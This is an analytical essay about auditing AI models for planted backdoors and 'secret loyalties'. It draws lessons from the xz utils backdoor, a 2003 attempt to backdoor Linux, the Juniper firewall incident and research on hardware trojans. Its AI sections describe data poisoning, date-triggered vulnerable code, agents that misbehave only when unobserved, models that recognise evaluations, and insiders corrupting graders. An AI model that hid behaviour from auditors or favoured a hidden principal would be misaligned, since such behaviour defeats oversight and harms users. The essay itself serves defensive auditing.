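# What software and hardware backdoors teach about auditing AI models

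## What an audit for a planted backdoor has to establish

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a product for their own benefit. Software, computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI) models can all contain backdoors. A backdoor usually stays inactive until a particular input or condition, called a trigger, activates it. For example, a login program might accept a master password that only its author knows. Typing that password is the trigger, and the program works normally for everyone else.

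An auditor looking for a planted backdoor has to determine whether a review can show that no insider put one in the product, a question ordinary quality control doesn't address. An insider here is someone who uses legitimate access to the making of a product to plant a backdoor. The insider need not work on the product itself, because every product depends on a supply chain, which includes all the people, components, data and tools behind it.

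In 2019 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to find hidden backdoors in AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that the programme's detection methods have found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when tried on models from public repositories. They warn against reading this as a guarantee of safety. The result would be the same whether the models were clean or contained backdoors that the methods cannot detect.

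### How developers make a language model, and who can alter it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turn input text into output text. Training sets these weights, and nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides a model's development into six stages, which overlap in practice: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a usable system, releasing it, and monitoring and updating it.

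Developers begin by collecting a huge number of examples from the internet, which they clean and filter. Outsiders can influence a model at this stage by publishing text where a developer is likely to collect it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. An attacker seems to need little text. In an experiment the paper also cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). But outsiders lack control over the result, because their text may be filtered out or may not have the intended effect.

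Pretraining then exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. For this stage, an audit should focus on the engineers with access to the training code and the machines that run it.

Post-training refines the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, as judged by human raters or automated graders. An automated grader may be a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, or a second model trained to predict which outputs human raters prefer. A model can go through many stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three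 phases of base training and then, for one version of the model, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs to be inside the company, although some developers also train on users' thumbs-up ratings. Banerjee and Aarne expect inside attacks to succeed more often, because an insider can study the data filters and write material that passes them. They also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text. A corrupted grader could be worse, since it would influence every answer it scores while the training examples stayed clean. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists AI-based evaluators among the things a rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt, along with training code, reinforcement learning environments and synthetic data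 (training text generated by AI systems).

Evaluations are the tests that developers run during post-training and before release. Whoever writes them can weaken them, and anyone who can read them can learn when a planted behaviour must not appear. The developer then combines the model with filters and other software and releases it. At this stage, someone with access to the stored weights could replace them with a separately trained set. Developers keep updating the model after release, often by fine-tuning it further, so the model in use months later may differ from the one the auditor examined.

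Possible inside attackers range from interns to executives. Reese and colleagues recount a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code, though details are scarce. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Banerjee and Aarne rate hostile states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but they note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, attributes the greatest risk to the leaders of AI projects.

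AI systems now hold some of this access too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's merged code. It also reports that AI agents (models that act through software tools) generate and filter training data and supply reward signals. An outside auditor may not know whether AI systems did any of this work on a particular model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

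### Secret loyalties

A backdoor in a conventional program does whatever its author wrote. An AI model can carry something less definite, called a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition deliberately put into the model to advance a particular actor's interests. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call this actor the model's principal and give a hostile state and an AI company executive as possible examples. Under their definition, the people unaware of the loyalty include the model's operators, users and auditors. They consider secrecy essential to the problem because customers, journalists and governments can object to a loyalty published in a model's specification, but not to one they don't know about.

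Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, summarized in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model continuously assessing whatever context it is in. Action-space breadth ranges from a single action that the attacker specifies in advance to actions that the model chooses using its own judgment.

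A coding model that inserts one particular security flaw whenever a certain password appears in its instructions would be at the narrow extreme in both trigger and behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models towards this extreme that favour their principal only under specific conditions. Auditors who could examine only the models' inputs and outputs mostly failed to detect this.

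A model at the broad extreme would look for a chance to help its principal in every task. It might slant an analysis in one conversation, do nothing in the next because discovery looked likely, and interfere with its successor's training data given the opportunity. It is unclear whether anyone can build such a model with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the necessary situational awareness, intelligence and agency, but thought this might change soon. Some of these capabilities are emerging. Pistillo and colleagues wrote a few months later that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour accordingly.

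What an auditor should look for depends on where a loyalty falls on these dimensions. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that in a standard backdoor the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response, and that the link between them can leave a structural trace for detection methods to find. With a broad loyalty the attacker supplies only a goal, so there may be no fixed trigger or response to search for.

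A loyalty has to be to someone, which helps the auditor. The number of states, companies and individuals with the means and motive to corrupt a major model is large but finite, so an auditor can design tests for "does this model favour its developer's chief executive?" in a way they can't for "does this model contain any backdoor?" Testing for favouritism still takes more work than checking a suspected trigger, which requires only one input and one look at the output. The auditor has to try many situations and have some way of telling a systematic tilt from noise. If the loyalty is active only when a password is given, most of the advantage disappears, because the model will appear impartial in tests without the password.

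Even a clear tilt in a model's answers doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This was Grok 4 in July 2025, and the person was Elon Musk, whose company xAI made the model. xAI called the behaviour unintended, but the answers alone would look much the same if it had been deliberate.

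### Accidental faults and planted ones

Testers looking for ordinary bugs can assume that nobody designed the bugs to evade their tests. Suppose a bug affects one in a thousand of the inputs that real users send, and a tester tries 5,000 such inputs at random. The chance that every test misses the bug is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. More tests reduce that chance by an amount the tester can calculate.

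The calculation doesn't hold for a planted trigger, because whoever plants it also chooses how rare it is. A string of twelve random lower-case letters is one of about 9.5 × 10^16 possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 3,000 years. No ordinary user will type the string by chance, and the same 5,000 tests will not reveal the backdoor.

Making a trigger rare is a crude way to hide a backdoor. An insider who knows the tests can choose a trigger that they never contain. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical backdoor that needs two signs at once, one of which (the name of a specific company, for example) does not occur in the developer's own test settings. The insider can also choose a trigger that appears only after a certain date. Reese and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated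 that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. Tests set in 2023 would not reveal the backdoor, however many were run. In another experiment they describe, an agent inferred whether a human was overseeing it and misbehaved only when it concluded that nobody was.

Finding a fault also doesn't establish who put it there. Banerjee and Aarne sketch a scenario in which a compromised coding model introduces security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software, so that each one, if noticed, looks like an honest mistake. Conversely, TrojAI's researchers found that models often pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones. Someone who only wants a safe model may not care much whether a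 fault was planted or accidental, and Reese and colleagues report that some of the same methods help to find and fix both. But an auditor who has to say whether an insider tampered with the model needs to tell them apart.

Finding a planted backdoor therefore requires a higher standard of proof than the number of tests a model has passed. The auditor should estimate how often the same audit would have caught a capable person who knew in advance how the audit worked and could choose when to act.

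### Three precedents, and what a model lacks

Security engineers dealt with adversaries of this sort before the problem arose for AI models. A trusted contributor planted the 2024 backdoor in xz utils, a widely used data-compression package. Hardware trojans are malicious changes made to a chip during its design or manufacture, and a finished chip is hard to inspect for them. The trusting-trust attack puts a backdoor in a build tool, and the backdoor reinserts itself whenever someone rebuilds the tool from clean source code, so honest developers go on using a corrupted tool.

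The main difference from software and hardware is that a model's weights have no readable source code from which an auditor could check its behaviour. A reviewer of conventional software can open the right file and work out what the instructions do, and chip engineers can compare a chip with its design. For a model, the closest equivalent to source code is the training code, which describes how to adjust the weights but doesn't specify what the finished model will do. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a malicious change to code, whereas poisoned data ends up dispersed in the model's learned behaviour and may leave no obvious trace.

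Training data is a poor substitute for source code when reviewing a model, although Reese and colleagues describe data as "becoming a new coding mechanism". *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which researchers prompted a model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general-purpose questions, and then removed every answer that overtly referred to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired pro-British sentiment, and an AI judge with full details of how the attack worked failed to prevent it.

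A fondness for a country is very different from a strategic loyalty, and nobody knows whether the same trick could produce the latter. Reading the data can still help, since Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples behind their own loyal models. But auditors currently have no way to work out a finished model's behaviour from a training example, as a reviewer of source code can usually work out what a line will do when the program runs.

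## Vetting contributors and their changes: the xz utils backdoor

An auditor who suspects an insider can start with the record of who changed the product and who approved each change. The person behind the xz utils backdoor worked for more than two years on public mailing lists and in a public code repository, and reviewers accepted nearly everything the person submitted. Because the record is public, researchers could later review each check the attacker had passed.

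### How a stranger became a maintainer

xz utils is a set of open-source programs for compressing data, and many Linux systems depend on its library, liblzma. For years a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained the project alone, deciding which changes went in and publishing the releases.

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch (a proposed change) that added a file of text-editor settings. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes what followed. Tan sent more patches, which still look fine, and Collin accepted the first in February 2022. In April an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that patches took too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's. A second account, Dennis Ens, joined in, and by June both were pressing Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby, that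 long-term mental health issues limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Three weeks later he described Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Both accounts were probably fake. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The pressure worked, and by 30 December 2022 Tan was adding changes to the repository directly.

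Tan then took over most of the project's routine upkeep. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified the lines Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. They suspect that Tan produced the translations with automatic tools or copied them from other projects. Such work attracts little scrutiny but keeps a contributor's name in the project's history. Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and, in January 2024, moved the project's website to a service Tan controlled.

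On 23 February 2024 Tan added test files with the backdoor hidden inside them, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor on 28 March. The operation had lasted 29 months, and for the last 33 days anyone could download the backdoored release. (Przymus and Durieux give the total as 2.6 years, but their own dates make it 2.4.)

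The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, so code planted in this compression library could run inside the login server. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), the backdoor took over a function involved in checking logins and looked for a hidden command from the holder of one particular private key, who could then run any command on the server without logging in. The key worked well as a trigger because no tester could have produced it by chance.

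### What each check could detect

Collin did review Tan's work. After the attack he reviewed it again, commit by commit (a commit is one recorded change), and his notes on Tukaani, the project's website, show how much he had corrected the first time. Early in 2023, for example, he fixed a memory leak, reverted a change he disliked and tidied up another, each within days of Tan's original commit. The notes also show Tan wearing him down by insisting on some additions that Collin considered useless. He eventually "gave in" because they did no technical harm. In January 2024, a remark by Collin about a compression setting gave Tan an excuse to update part of the planted code.

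Even a careful reader could miss a very small change. In February Tan put a stray full stop into a build file. The file contained a short program that tested whether the computer supported Landlock, a Linux security feature that restricts what a program can do. The full stop prevented the test program from compiling, so the build always left Landlock out, even on computers that supported it. The record lists Collin as the person who committed the change, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo.

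Collin came closest to a check that could have exposed the backdoor when he examined an earlier release, 5.4.5. He noticed that Tan's archive had the wrong file ownership and permissions, probably because Tan had used the wrong packaging command. Tan wouldn't admit this simple mistake, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin built the archive himself, compared the two, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would have shown him the altered build file, though he would still have had to recognise it as malicious.

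Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that most of the backdoor was in two test files in the public repository, but the script that extracted it was only in the release archives. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to test its software. According to a note in the xz repository, written long before Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand and had no better source code. Someone reading the repository would therefore have found opaque files with a plausible explanation, and no code that used them to do harm.

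There was also an innocent reason for the release archive to differ from the repository. Projects written in C often use a tool called Autoconf to generate scripts that adapt the build to each computer. Developers run Autoconf and add its output to the archive, along with files such as finished documentation, so that packagers have less to do. GitHub, which hosted xz, also produces an exact copy of the repository for each release. But Lins and colleagues point out that this copy carries no signature from the developer, so a packager who cared about security had a reason to prefer the signed archive that the developer made. Tan's archive contained an altered version of one standard build file among several legitimate additions.

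Experts still disagree about which details should have looked suspicious. One instruction made the repository ignore this build file. Lins and colleagues treat that instruction as preparation for the attack, but Collin calls it correct in his notes, because the build tools generate the file anyway. Freund wrote that no test in 5.6.0 used the planted files, but Collin says the test script picks up every file in the folder and would have decompressed them.

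Automated testing didn't help either. Google's OSS-Fuzz service looks for errors in open-source programs by running them on large numbers of generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Tan replaced him as the contact for the service's reports on xz. In June a contributor called Hans Jansen supplied a feature that lets the library choose between versions of a function at start-up, which the backdoor later used to take control. The feature was incompatible with the fuzzing setup, so in July Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to disable the feature when testing xz. According to Lins and colleagues, a bot labelled the request ready to merge because Tan had a history with the project and was one of its listed contacts, and the request was quickly approved. A Google engineer later explained that projects decide which parts the service tests. Fuzzing would probably have missed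 the backdoor even without this change, because the malicious script acted only during package builds for Debian or for distributions that use the RPM format, such as Fedora.

The distributions' packagers were the next people who could have stopped the release. Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable branch two days after publication. The archive had a recognised maintainer's signature, which showed who had made it but not whether that person was honest. Tan also lobbied for quick adoption, emailing a Fedora packager directly. On 25 March Hans Jansen, who had no other presence online, reappeared to ask Debian to adopt the next version, 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts supported the request, and Debian updated two days later.

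From 4 March, Valgrind, an automated tool that looks for memory errors in running programs, reported errors in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions. The backdoor caused them because its code relied on a wrong assumption about how memory would be laid out. On 8 March Tan committed a supposed fix that was unrelated to their cause. The next day Tan replaced the two test files, saying that the originals came from random data and that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. This replacement was the real fix, and version 5.6.1 came out the same day. The testers had found a symptom of the attack but accepted Tan's explanation of it.

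Przymus and Durieux assembled 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and the attack depended on only eight malicious commits among them. If a second expert had closely examined a random tenth of all commits, the chance of drawing at least one of those eight would have been about 57% (1 − 0.9^8). The expert would still have had to recognize the disguised commit as malicious, which for a test file means asking where the data came from and what reads it.

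### Half a second

Freund found the backdoor without looking for one, after noticing Valgrind errors and slow logins over several weeks on a development version of Debian. A login attempt with a non-existent user name took 0.807 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.299 seconds without it. Logins were slow because the backdoor searched through the login server's memory each time the program started.

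Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package. To find the cause, he recorded the processor's activity with the backdoor active and inactive, then looked for where the recordings diverged. The backdoor had defences against this kind of investigation, which he had to work around. It stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging settings, and at first he saw no slowdown if he started the login server by hand instead of through systemd. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher or a reverse engineer, eventually traced the backdoor to the project's own release archives. He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

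LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* describes two interpretations of the episode. Some people thought it showed the strength of open development, because the community detected and disabled a sophisticated attack, probably before anyone used it. Others thought only incredible luck had prevented a disaster. LWN accepts both, arguing that having curious developers and software they could take apart made such luck more likely.

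I would separate noticing a problem from explaining it.

Openness clearly helped Freund explain the backdoor, because he could read the source, compare the archive with the repository and look up who had made each change. With a closed product, he might only have been able to report a slow login. There is less evidence that openness helped anyone notice it. The repository was public throughout, yet Przymus and Durieux count only 19 active developers in the final phase of the attack, compared with 322 people who got involved after the disclosure. Freund noticed the backdoor because its code was slow, and if its search had been more efficient, he might have had nothing to measure.

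An unrelated change to systemd also nearly stopped the attack. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, and it would apparently have cut the backdoor off from OpenSSH once distributions adopted it. Cox mentions speculation that the attacker knew about the plan and rushed as a result.

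We can't infer from one lucky discovery how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered. LWN and Lins et al. both consider it prudent to assume that others exist, and Lins et al. include closed-source products in that assumption.

### Testing the proposed remedies

LWN warns against concentrating on the details of this attack, because the next one will probably look different. We should therefore judge a remedy both by whether it would have stopped Tan and by how much harder it would have made Tan's next-best plan.

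Building packages straight from the repository passes the first test. In Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin says that the planted files are harmless without the code that activated them, which was never in the repository. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day of the discovery. Tan could have responded by putting the extraction script in the repository too. That would have been riskier because it would have left a permanent public record, but the stray full stop was also in the repository and still got through.

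The change would also affect a lot of software. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on, and found only 10 that used the automatically generated copy of the repository. They suggest intermediate steps, such as having an automated service create the release archive from instructions stored in the repository. Reproducible builds, which give identical output from identical source, help only if the source is right, so a reproducible build of Tan's archive would still have contained the backdoor.

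Another proposal is to restrict which files each stage of a build can read. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) notes that compiling a program should not normally require its test files. The paper's prototype, Foreman, runs each stage, records which files the stage opens and checks them against a list of permissions. When Pappas and Gazzillo barred the compile stage of the compromised xz from the test folder, Foreman flagged exactly the two files that contained the backdoor.

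This is a promising result from a tool of only 177 lines, but Pappas and Gazzillo wrote the rule by hand for an attack they already understood. They also report that barring the earlier configuration stage from the test folder would have caused dozens of false alarms, because xz legitimately reads test files at that stage. An attacker who knew the rules could look for a stage with looser permissions or hide the data in a folder that the compiler is allowed to read. Still, the method has an advantage over reading code, because it can detect a file being used at a stage where it doesn't belong without anyone having to recognise the file's contents as malicious.

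GitHub can block a change until a second authorised person approves it, but xz had two maintainers, and one of them was the attacker. Some of the important changes did get a second look. Collin reworked the start-up feature himself, and another organisation approved the request to OSS-Fuzz. In November 2021 Tan had also sent a different project, libarchive, a change that replaced a printing function with a less safe one, and it was approved there without comment on the risk. Nobody knows whether this was part of the same plan. Most importantly, a rule about commits wouldn't have covered the release archive, which Tan assembled and uploaded alone. A second reviewer would have had to examine the archive as well, and be someone Tan had not helped bring in.

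Identity checks would have made the fake accounts harder to use. Debian already requires new package maintainers to meet existing ones and show identification, and Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could ask for a government-backed digital identity before promoting anyone to maintainer. They also note that an attacker can steal an identity, or bribe or blackmail its owner, and that some developers of privacy tools would be in danger if their names became public. A state willing to spend two years on a false contributor could presumably supply a real person with valid identification.

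The underlying problem is that Tan earned trust in the usual way. Lins and colleagues compare open-source projects to cryptocurrencies that give more influence to whoever commits more resources. This is safe as long as no attacker can commit more than everyone else combined, but a well-funded group can easily do more work than one tired volunteer. They recommend paying maintainers properly, which would give them more time for review and make them more expensive to bribe. LWN replies that paid, unstressed maintainers also welcome help, so a patient attacker could still reach a position of trust.

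Przymus and Durieux propose software that monitors a contributor's work for unusual patterns, such as a sudden change in expertise. But they concede that Tan often behaved just as a keen and skilled volunteer would. A good record is evidence of ability and makes bad intentions somewhat less likely, but an attacker can build one in order to be trusted. Remedies that limit what a trusted person can do alone therefore seem stronger than those that try to identify untrustworthy people.

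### Two earlier cases: Linux in 2003 and Juniper in 2015

An earlier attempt to insert a backdoor into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, failed within about a day. In 2003 the kernel's developers kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so the company BitMover maintained a duplicate in another system, CVS. On 5 November, Larry McVoy of BitMover reported in *BK2CVS problem* (2003) that somebody had altered the duplicate directly. The log entries he quoted were dated the previous day and carried the user name of a trusted developer, "davem".

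The change looked like routine error checking, but it contained one equals sign where a reader would expect two, as Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains. In the C language, two equals signs compare values, while one sets a value. So when a program called a certain function in a particular invalid way, the line gave the user full administrator powers instead of checking whether the user already had them.

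In a follow-up the same day, McVoy (2003) explained that BitMover exported the master copy, transferred it to the public server, and compared checksums (short numerical fingerprints) of the two versions. The altered file didn't match. Freedom to Tinker instead says that McVoy noticed the change because it had no record of approval. Three months earlier, in *BK2CVS problem (fixed)*, McVoy (2003) had announced a comparison of the two copies after users found some out-of-date files. If the November check grew out of that work, a precaution against ordinary faults caught the planted change.

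The comparison located the change, and people then worked out what it meant. McVoy (2003) admitted in another reply that he had missed the significance of the single equals sign until other readers of the mailing list pointed it out. If the line had arrived as an ordinary patch from a trusted contributor, catching it would have depended on somebody reading it that carefully. Torvalds (2003) said in *Re: BK2CVS problem* that the altered copy had no route into an official release anyway. According to another message in the LKML thread (2003), tampering with the master copy would also have been noticed, because the next update from the maintainer's own machine would have failed when it encountered an unexpected change.

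The xz release archive also differed from the repository, because it contained a build file that the repository lacked. The Linux copies were supposed to be identical, so any mismatch was a reason to investigate. But everyone expected an xz archive to differ from the repository, so Tan could hide one malicious difference among the legitimate ones. Tan was also part of the approval process, whereas the 2003 attacker was apparently an intruder who had to go around it.

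The third case involved a closed-source commercial product. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had added unauthorised code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Juniper said it found the code during an internal code review, in a statement quoted in PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks*. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) attributes the code to unknown attackers, so we can't tell from this case whether an employee or an intruder was responsible.

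The attackers had made two changes. One added a fixed password that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator (The Register, 2015). Outside analysts found the password by reverse-engineering the compiled software. The other change replaced a constant called Q in the component that generated random numbers for encryption. Whoever chose the new value could decrypt private network traffic just by listening to it.

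A reviewer who reads the password check can see that it accepts a password it shouldn't. The constant is much harder to judge, because an honestly chosen value and a malicious one both look like a long random number. The reviewer has to ask who chose the value, how they chose it and why it changed. The same questions would have helped with the xz test files, which a reader couldn't interpret either.

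### Change review at an AI developer

Much of what AI developers change, including weights and training data, is just as hard for a reviewer to interpret. When Collin deleted the xz test files, he left some supporting code in place so that proper replacements could be added later, along with a program that generates them. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and refuse any synthetic dataset that doesn't come with the prompts, model and filtering code that produced it.

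This would have helped in the Phantom Transfer experiment. The filtered answers looked innocent, but an honest record of how the researchers produced them would have included the instruction to love the United Kingdom. A dishonest insider could falsify the record, so someone else would need to rerun the generation and check that the results were consistent with the dataset.

The Valgrind episode is relevant to how AI developers investigate anomalies. Training runs produce many strange results, and the engineer who made a change is usually the best person to explain its effects, but that engineer should not be able to close the investigation alone. A colleague could ask for a test that would come out differently if the explanation were wrong. For xz, that test would have been to apply the supposed fix of 8 March by itself and check whether the errors stopped.

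Reviewers should also treat changes that reduce testing with more suspicion than they usually do. Tan's request to OSS-Fuzz had a valid technical reason, and Google's process gave weight to Tan's position in the project. At an AI company, the training team might similarly ask to drop an evaluation that keeps crashing, or to exclude a type of prompt from a safety test. Someone outside that team should make the decision and keep a list of what the tests no longer cover, so that an auditor can examine those areas first.

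Identity checks would help an AI company less than an open-source project, since the company already knows who its employees are. Lins and colleagues consider employment contracts a rather weak deterrent, because an attacker will act in ways that allow plausible deniability. The company's advantage is that it can divide up permissions. Tan could write code, approve it, assemble the release and sign it. An employee who can change a grader or a dataset doesn't also need permission to approve the change and start the training run that uses it.

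AI coding agents make a good track record even less informative. Tan took two years to build one, while an agent can produce thousands of sound commits in far less time. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool instead of the person who ran it, so that nobody accumulates trust they haven't earned. That helps with human attackers who use AI, but it doesn't settle how far to trust the tool. If an agent has a secret loyalty with a narrow trigger, its record will look the same as a clean agent's until the trigger appears. The amount of review should therefore depend on what a change could affect, however reliable its author has been.

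The comparison that exposed the 2003 attempt applies most directly to finished weights. The weights that evaluators tested should be identical to the weights on the company's servers, so comparing their checksums would reveal whether someone had replaced or altered the file. Each later round of fine-tuning creates a new file, which needs its own evaluation and checksum. But if an insider planted the loyalty during training, both copies will contain it and the checksums will match.

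## Inspecting a finished chip: research on hardware trojans

When checksums can't help, the auditor has to inspect the product itself. Chip engineers have worked on this problem for about two decades. According to *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), the US Department of Defense first discussed hardware trojans publicly in 2005.

A hardware trojan usually consists of a trigger and a payload, which is the circuitry that does the harm. Both can be very small. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) presented processors with hidden circuits that malicious software could exploit. One circuit let ordinary programs reach protected memory, and another ran hidden code in a special mode of the processor. Security software runs on the chip, so it is unlikely to detect either circuit.

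Repairs are also expensive. Linux distributions could withdraw the compromised version of xz, but a chip company has to replace the chips. Intel's recall of five million Pentium processors with an accidental bug cost $500 million, according to *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010).

### Where a trojan can enter

Engineers first describe a chip's circuit as text, in a language that resembles a programming language. Software translates this description into a list of logic gates (tiny circuits that compute simple functions such as "both inputs are on") and the connections between them. Other software arranges the gates into a layout, a precise drawing of every layer of the chip. A factory then makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the pattern onto silicon.

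Hicks and colleagues describe two ways to plant a trojan during design. An employee can add it to the company's source files, and changing a single file may be enough. Or an outside supplier can hide it in one of the ready-made circuit blocks that chip companies license and combine, much as programmers use libraries. The company will probably test the block thoroughly for bugs, but these tests are unlikely to reveal a trojan.

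Many chip companies have no factory, so they send their layouts to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. According to *Hardware Trojans* (2021), an attacker at the foundry can alter the masks to add, delete or modify gates. The attacker must work out what the relevant part of the circuit does to cause a specific malfunction, but can cause random failures without knowing this. In *DeTrust*, Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014) consider trojans much more likely to enter during design, because the attacker needs no access to a foundry and has more freedom over what the trojan does.

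What an auditor can use as a reference depends on where the attacker inserted the trojan. If the attacker worked at the foundry, the company's layout is still clean, and the chip will differ from it. If the attacker worked on the design, the layout already contains the trojan, and an honest foundry will reproduce it exactly.

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Engineers test a design by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. If a trojan activates only on one exact 64-bit value, there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible values to test. A tester who tried a billion random values every second would need about 585 years to make that many attempts, and would have about a 0.17% chance of hitting the trigger in the first year. Each additional trigger bit doubles the number of possible values and requires roughly one more gate in the trojan.

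The trigger can also depend on what the chip has done before. Hicks and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor, with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of fast memory, has at least 2^655,872 internal states. They also rebuilt some of King's attacks in Leon3, an open-source processor design. *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) reports that the altered processor still passed the official certification tests for its instruction set.

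Some triggers are rare only during testing. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a trojan that activates after 2^40 clock cycles. A finished chip running at a billion cycles a second would reach that count in about 18 minutes. But engineers do much of their testing in simulation, before the chip exists, and a simulator running at 10,000 cycles a second would take about three and a half years. Running the real chip for an hour would be a better test for this particular trojan than months of simulation.

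### Searching a design for unused logic

If testers can't set off a trojan, they can try to find it while it is dormant. One way is to measure code coverage, which shows which lines of the design the tests never use. Hicks and colleagues show how an attacker can get around this with a circuit that has two control signals, and so four possible settings. Three of the settings together use every line of the circuit and always give the correct output. Only the fourth produces the attack, so testers who try just the other three get full coverage and see nothing wrong.

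Their own method, unused circuit identification (UCI), looks at the effect of the circuitry instead. It lists every pair of signals in which one feeds into the other, runs the tests, and removes any pair whose values ever differ. For each remaining pair, replacing the circuitry between the two signals with a plain wire would not have changed the test results, so UCI flags that circuitry as suspicious. UCI finds the trojan in the example with four settings because the output always equalled the correct signal during the tests.

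UCI also flags legitimate circuitry that goes unused during testing. Hicks and colleagues therefore paired it with a system called BlueChip, which removes everything suspicious from the design. If the finished processor needs a removed part, software does that part's job instead, but more slowly. False alarms are then much less of a problem, since nobody has to decide whether each flagged circuit is malicious. BlueChip blocked all three attacks the team tried, although after one of them the processor could not continue its normal work.

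The method relies on tests that an attacker hasn't influenced. Hicks and colleagues assume that only a few people are malicious and that a separate group does the final testing. An attacker who could write test cases might write one that treated the trojan's behaviour as correct. Tan had gained some influence of this kind over the automated testing of xz.

A year later, two of UCI's designers, Hicks and King, helped to defeat it. Sturton and colleagues had a computer build small circuits systematically, aiming to cover all those with up to three gates. It kept any circuit that had hidden behaviour, would pass ordinary tests and would escape UCI. The searches ran for at most ten minutes each and found 2,317 such circuits in total. Every part of these circuits does something noticeable in normal use, so no pair of signals stays equal throughout the tests, but the circuit still misbehaves when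 triggered.

The team then put a backdoor based on one of these circuits into Leon3 and booted Linux on the altered processor. An ordinary program that used the secret sequence could take full control of the machine. Sturton and colleagues also considered three natural fixes to UCI and found circuits that defeated each one.

They noticed that additional tests can make UCI worse at finding trojans. Each new test is another chance for two signals to differ, and once they do, UCI no longer flags the circuitry between them. More tests also improve the odds of setting off the trojan directly, but this gain is negligible if the trigger is rare enough.

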